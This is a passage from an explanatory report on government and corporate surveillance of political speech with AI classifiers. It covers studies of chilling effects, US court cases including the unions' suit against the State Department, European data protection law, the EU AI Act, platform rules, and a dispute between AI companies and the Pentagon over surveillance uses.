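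Similar accounts come from democracies. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2008 study of more than 70 American activist organisations, in which people reported that surveillance deterred new members, made money and meeting places harder to find, and led groups to avoid contentious issues. Muslim students and community organisers in New York described mistrust after learning of a police surveillance programme. A researcher who studied British activists targeted by undercover police preferred the word "derailing" to "chilling", because the activists had changed direction and lost opportunities but hadn't given up.

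Murray and colleagues think it likely that people everywhere experience such effects to some degree, especially those at odds with the state. The American and British research makes this plausible for activists but is much weaker evidence about ordinary users, who may never have met a police officer or suspected a friend. The interviews also do not measure how common each effect is, and they probably missed people whom surveillance had driven out of politics, because the researchers looked for people whose work involved holding the government to account.

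### Who or what people think is watching

Few respondents in any of these studies could know whether a classifier, an official or an informer had noticed them. In the PEN survey, 7% were certain that the government had read their emails or listened to their calls, and another 20% suspected it, but they could not check. The union questionnaire defined the programme simply as "monitoring or surveillance" of social media. One UAW member mentioned news reports that the government was using AI, while others described strangers filming protests.

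Their precautions suggest that they were guarding against several kinds of surveillance. Union members withdrew old likes and unfollowed accounts, which makes sense as a defense against software, since Aldayel and Magdy showed that likes and follows can reveal a person's stance even without posts. Wearing a mask at a rally also protects against people who compile lists by hand, and ICE took most of the names in its investigation of pro-Palestinian protesters from such a list.

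Murray and colleagues argue that researchers can't realistically isolate the effect of one surveillance technique when governments use several together. Their argument fits activists who face both phone interception and informers, but it also means that these interviews can't show how much more people would say if a government stopped using classifiers and kept its other techniques.

Some people may mainly fear that an official will make them explain their online activity in person. In *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025) surveyed 384 people and interviewed 30 who had experienced censorship and false information in countries including China, Iran and the United States. They propose social platforms that would let users give a credible, harmless account of their activity if the authorities forced them to explain it.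 They designed this for places such as Iran and China, but suggest it may now be relevant to people travelling to the United States.

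## Court rulings, laws and company rules

The three unions surveyed their members partly to gather evidence for a judge. A US federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. People who stay silent for fear of surveillance often can't prove that anyone was watching them, and judges have disagreed since the 1970s about when their silence counts as an injury.

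### When silence counts as an injury

*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned a US Army programme that collected information about civilian protesters, much of it from newspapers and public meetings, and stored it in a data bank. Political activists argued that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" isn't enough and that plaintiffs must show a specific harm or the threat of one. The activists' lawyer had conceded that the activists themselves weren't intimidated. People who are frightened by such a programme tend not to sue, so those who do sue are poor evidence of its effect on speech.

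The Court split the same way in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They expected the NSA to intercept their conversations with clients and sources abroad, and some had paid to travel to meet these people in person. The Court said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five events. Officials would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Even if each step were 80% likely once the previous one had happened, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The Court also refused to count the travel costs as an injury, because people can't create standing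 to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

This makes a secret programme hard to challenge while it stays secret. Just over three months after the decision, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the group had standing to challenge the collection of those records.

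The US Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) gave plaintiffs who fear surveillance a more helpful precedent. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious nonprofit for information about its donors. According to a summary by Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), the Court held unanimously that the subpoena injured the group as soon as it was issued, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors from associating with the group. But the Court contrasted the attorney general's targeting of one organisation with *Laird*, where the plaintiffs had objected to the mere existence of a programme.

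### The unions' case against the State Department

Three unions, the UAW, CWA and AFT, are suing the State Department, DHS and two DHS agencies, ICE and USCIS. Four of their seven claims rely on the First Amendment. They argue that the government watches noncitizens for views it disfavours, threatens them into silence, forces them to reveal their social media accounts, and prevents other members from hearing what they would have said. The other three claims rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency actions. The unions want the judge to stop the programme and order the agencies to delete the records it has produced.

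In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York denied that there was a single programme. It said the unions had constructed one from press statements, news reports and a few arrests by agencies with different jobs and technologies. It noted that a March 2025 cable to consular officers, which the unions cite, allows them to revoke a visa only if they have specific information that makes the holder ineligible, not on suspicion. It also pointed to findings in another case that surveillance technology had not identified the three green card holders whose arrests the unions describe.

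The government's lawyers also disputed that everyone is being watched. According to the unions' own complaint, USCIS completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, very few compared with the roughly 55 million people who hold US visas. However, USCIS is only one of the agencies involved, and automated scanning might not appear in that count.

The unions had described 23 anonymous members who changed their behaviour. The government replied that only two of them had a pending application that could expose them to a social media check, and that the unions hadn't described anyone who had lost an immigration benefit because of such a check. One of the two had deleted an account and made another private. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the US Attorney's Office argued that this member had little basis to complain about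 having to make accounts public after doing the opposite, reasoning that would let the steps people take to protect themselves weaken their case.

More than half of the UAW respondents who changed their social media activity were citizens, whom the alleged programme doesn't cover. Similarly, the government argued that this was a sign they had misunderstood the programme. Some may have, but many said they were protecting noncitizens they knew.

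In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions' lawyers argued that being watched because of one's views is an injury even if it silences no one. To decide whether surveillance chills speech, they proposed an objective test of whether the government's conduct would deter a person of ordinary firmness. They argued that *Laird* was different because the activists in that case could point only to possible future misuse of the files, whereas the current government has revoked visas, detained people and announced that it will do so again.

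The two sides also disagreed about *First Choice*. Smith (2026) reports in *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit* that the unions cited the decision within a week. The government replied that New Jersey had targeted a named organisation, whereas warnings addressed to "everyone" don't threaten anyone in particular. This argument is strong if the warnings were mostly empty threats, but not if officials really do read everyone's posts.

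The government also raised a defence unrelated to speech, based on provisions of immigration law that send challenges to deportation to immigration courts and then appeals courts. The unions said they were challenging surveillance, not deportations. They cited a 1999 Supreme Court opinion that listed a decision to watch a suspect among the actions that one of these provisions doesn't cover.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in Manhattan ruled that the case could go ahead (EFF, 2026). Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling. It is a real victory, since standing decides most challenges of this kind. But it settles none of the disputed facts, because a judge normally accepts plausible allegations as true at this stage, and the government had offered no evidence.

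The unions still have to prove that the agencies run a common programme, that it picks out people by viewpoint, and that it caused their members to stay silent. They can now seek internal documents, which might show for the first time whether software sorts posts by opinion and how often it is wrong. The agencies will probably resist releasing these documents on security grounds.

### Rulings on the visa policies

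In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended a State Department policy while *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) continued. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of Americans. That December, a cable reportedly told consular officers to search skilled-work visa applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for jobs such as fact-checking and content moderation. The department then barred five people from the country, including the leaders of two of the coalition's member organisations, and said it was ready to bar more.

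The coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries who study technology companies. Noncitizen members had refused to put their names on its annual report or travel to its summit in Berlin. It had stopped holding events in the United States and split its next summit in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that nobody would have to cross a border. The government called the members' fears unfounded and cited *Clapper*. Boasberg replied that members who do the same work as people the department has already punished "need not speculate". Because the threat was real, he counted the coalition's extra spending as part of its injury, whereas the *Clapper* majority had dismissed travel costs as self-inflicted.

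He also found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint. A probable violation is the legal standard for a temporary order, and a court could still reach the opposite conclusion after a full trial.

The unions may find it harder to prove their case than the coalition did. The coalition is small, its members all do the kind of work the policy names, and it submitted sworn statements about particular events and costs. The unions are far larger, and the government has no interest in most of their members. The coalition's case also shows that such a policy needs little software, since a CV is enough to identify a fact-checker.

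*AAUP v. Rubio*, the case in which an ICE official testified about Canary Mission, is the only one of the three that has gone to trial. In September 2025, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that officials had unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech in order to silence others. His January 2026 remedy was narrower, protecting only noncitizen members of the two associations that sued. If a member's immigration status is changed for the worse, the court will presume the change is retaliation unless the government shows otherwise. Young's reasoning doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

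In *Doc Society v. Blinken* (2023), two documentary film organisations challenged the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. The judge dismissed the case because Congress and the president have broad discretion over immigration. The ruling doesn't contradict the other two, because it concerned a rule for all applicants rather than a search for particular opinions. But it suggests that a court may accept the collection of data from which someone could later build a list of critics.

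### The argument that public posts are public

Officials can defend much of this monitoring by pointing out that anyone may read a public post. The Supreme Court said in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. It would also be odd if advertisers, journalists and foreign governments could read a threat against a school but the local police could not. On this view, someone who publishes an opinion has accepted that strangers, including police officers, will see it.

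The argument that people have little privacy in their public posts is weaker when a system reads everything than when one officer reads one post. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though anybody could have seen the person in the street. Following someone for that long used to require a team of officers, and the expense protected most people from it. Classifiers remove a similar practical protection, because officers no longer have to read posts by hand. But the comparison is limited, because phones create location records automatically, while people choose to post.

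Compiling posts also produces information that none of them contains. In 1989 the Court recognised a privacy interest in FBI criminal history files, although many of the individual entries were already public somewhere. Lee and colleagues show something similar for political opinions, where combining dozens of weak guesses about a person can produce a fairly reliable one. Someone who posts about films, fishing and a hospital appointment may therefore reveal their party without knowing it.

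The law can also limit how long officials keep the material. John Catt, a British peace campaigner with no criminal record, attended demonstrations where police recorded his presence and appearance in a database on "domestic extremism". In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had reason to collect the information but ruled that keeping it for so long violated his right to privacy, even though he had done everything in public. The court also warned that keeping records of peaceful protest could have a chilling effect.

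The fourth reply is that a ministry isn't entitled to single out critics of the Assembly Act just because their posts are public. Similarly, a police officer may watch any car on a public road, but an officer who stops only cars with opposition stickers is discriminating by viewpoint. This objection seems to deserve the most weight against a dissent classifier because it doesn't depend on privacy and applies even if the software reads only public posts, makes no mistakes and deletes everything after a week.

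Viewpoint discrimination is usually hard to prove because officials rarely write down that they singled someone out for an opinion. A stance classifier could make it easier to prove, because its users have to name a target, such as a policy or politician, and define what counts as "against" it. Those settings are a written record of what the institution was looking for.

The argument about public posts also doesn't cover forcing people to disclose their accounts, because the link between a pseudonymous post and its writer isn't public. As EFF points out, the federal appeals court for New York held in 2024 that requiring gun licence applicants to list their social media accounts would effectively make them give up pseudonymous speech.

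### American rules on files about opinions

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after scandals that included the Army's files on protesters. One provision forbids federal agencies from keeping a record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person consents, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

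This provision comes close to banning federal lists of dissenters. It covers a file that links a named account to the label "against the Assembly Act", because the file describes how someone uses their right to speak, but it doesn't cover a daily total of critical posts if the agency keeps no names with it.

The Privacy Act's gaps matter most for the people current programmes target. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa can't use it. It doesn't bind state police or private companies. An agency can also describe almost any monitoring of protest as a way to find threats, and courts disagree about how long that justification lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the editor of an anti-war website because the memo no longer served a law enforcement purpose. The federal appeals court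 in Washington, D.C., ruled in 1996 that the FBI could keep a record that was relevant when it was made.

The *Garris* ruling shows that the provision can work, but one deleted memo after years of litigation is a modest result. Damages are even harder to obtain. In 2012 the Supreme Court limited them under the Act to proven financial loss, which people who stop posting about politics seldom suffer.

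The legal protections for people whose employers watch them depend on the employer and the state. The First Amendment restricts public universities but not private companies. California bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and New York protects some political activity outside working hours. In states without such laws, a private employer can often fire someone for a political post, however it found the post.

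### European rules for companies and police

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the article also covers sensitive information an organisation can infer indirectly. It would therefore normally cover a label giving the political stance of a named account.

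Article 9 has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, substantial public interest, research with safeguards, and data that a person has "manifestly made public". European courts interpret the last exception more narrowly than the similar American argument about public posts. In a 2024 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that a man's mention of his sexual orientation in a public discussion did not allow the company to process other data about his orientation. By the same logic, someone who publicly criticises the Assembly Act makes only that opinion public, so the exception would not cover inferring the rest of their politics from their likes. When an exception applies, the organisation still needs a legal basis and must follow the GDPR's other rules.

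In 2021, France's data protection authority fined the chemical company Monsanto €400,000 over a file on more than 200 politicians, journalists, scientists and campaigners. A consultancy had scored each of them from 1 to 5 on matters such as their influence and their support for Monsanto. The authority fined the company mainly for not telling these people about the file, and said that creating such a file for lobbying wasn't illegal in itself.

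In 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, €2,700, and one of its researchers €1,200. They had analysed tweets about a French political scandal to trace the discussion's origin, classified some of the accounts by political leaning, and published files with data on about 55,000 accounts. The authority said that data on public social media still have legal protection. The organisation's fine was about five cents an account, which would not deter a company with a paying client. Both decisions came years after the events, and neither concerned a government.

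Police forces follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets them process data revealing political opinions only when it is "strictly necessary" and they have safeguards in place. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. The directive also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. On paper, these protections are better than those most Americans have, but national authorities have to enforce them against their own police. Neither the directive nor the GDPR covers national security, and intelligence services are among the most likely users of a dissent classifier.

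### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's political opinions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. A police force that tried to guess people's politics from photographs would violate the ban, but it does not cover guesses based on what people write in their posts, which is much better evidence.

The Act bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban too applies only to biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not sentiment analysis of what they wrote. An employer could therefore run sentiment analysis on staff messages without breaking the ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR and employment law.

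Two other bans could apply to text. One forbids scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A city that refused housing to people with a history of hostile posts would probably break it. The other forbids using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime. Neither ban stops an institution from compiling a list of critics if it only reads the list.

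The Act also imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on certain high-risk uses, including some profiling by police and monitoring of workers. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. They would require more care in monitoring but would not forbid it. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. Violating the bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the bans are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

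### Platforms that ban surveillance

Social media companies control the easiest way to collect large numbers of posts. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Geofeedia, a company that sold monitoring software to police, had used data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to follow protests. All three platforms cut off its access. The next year, Facebook and Instagram explicitly banned developers from using their data for surveillance tools. X's rules for developers now also forbid them to infer a user's political affiliation or beliefs, but allow aggregate analysis, such as measuring public opinion, if it stores no personal data.

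Platforms' bans on using their data for surveillance have worked best against companies that depend on official access to that data. Even then, platforms have to decide what counts as surveillance, and Dataminr kept its access to Twitter's data while sending alerts about protests to police.

Companies that collect posts without permission are harder to stop. In December 2021, Facebook's owner, Meta, banned Cobwebs, the maker of Tangles, and removed about 200 accounts that Cobwebs and its customers had used. Meta said it had seen them target activists and opposition politicians in Hong Kong and Mexico. Less than four years later, ICE bought Tangles, whose advertised sources still included Facebook.

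Platforms can sue over data collection, but American courts have limited their power over public pages. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public posts while logged out. The ruling protects researchers and journalists who study the platforms as well as companies that sell surveillance. A platform could block both groups by hiding posts from anyone without an account, but then fewer people could read public debate.

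### AI companies and the Pentagon

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models for surveillance and for profiling people's sensitive characteristics. OpenAI has enforced its rules by closing the accounts of users who sought help with monitoring systems for Chinese officials. A company can't enforce its rules this way when customers run a downloaded model, because it can't see what they are doing.

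Companies find it harder to refuse governments. In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had angered the White House by not letting contractors use its models for some surveillance work by agencies such as the FBI and ICE. The disagreement became public in early 2026 during negotiations with the Pentagon, which already used Anthropic's models and wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful" uses. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

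The Pentagon replied that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, that such surveillance was already illegal, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military used lawful tools. The last point has some merit, because voters can't remove a company's executives. But much of what this report describes is, or may be, lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can buy records of people's movements and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore gives little protection where the law has gaps.

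On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause stating that the military would not intentionally use the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "intentionally", it is arguable whether the clause covers data collected for another purpose.

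Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure while it considered a separate case. Anthropic had kept to its rule despite considerable harm to the company, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a line in a usage policy. But the rule bound only one supplier, and the government could turn to another within hours. The rule also concerned Americans, so it offered little protection to people abroad.

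### A proposed ban for police

Under a proposal from October 2026, police forces that receive federal money could not use sentiment analysis on whole populations. Unlike a company's policy, this condition would apply to any model the police used.

Federal funding already comes with a similar condition. A regulation that long predates LLMs prohibits certain federally funded intelligence databases, which police forces share, from holding information about someone's political views unless it relates directly to a crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. That rule applies when information is added to a database, whereas a ban on population-wide analysis would apply earlier, when software is used to select whose posts to examine.

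Its effect would depend on the definitions. A ban limited to sentiment analysis would not cover stance detection, which is more useful for finding critics because it can identify them whatever their tone. The term "population-wide" might not cover a search of the 500,000 people who post about the Assembly Act. In the earlier example, that search would give police a much more accurate list of opponents than scanning everyone. A condition on grants would also normally bind state and local forces, not federal agencies such as ICE. A broader rule could forbid any police force to sort identifiable people by their lawful opinions without evidence of a crime, regardless of the type of software or the number of people covered.
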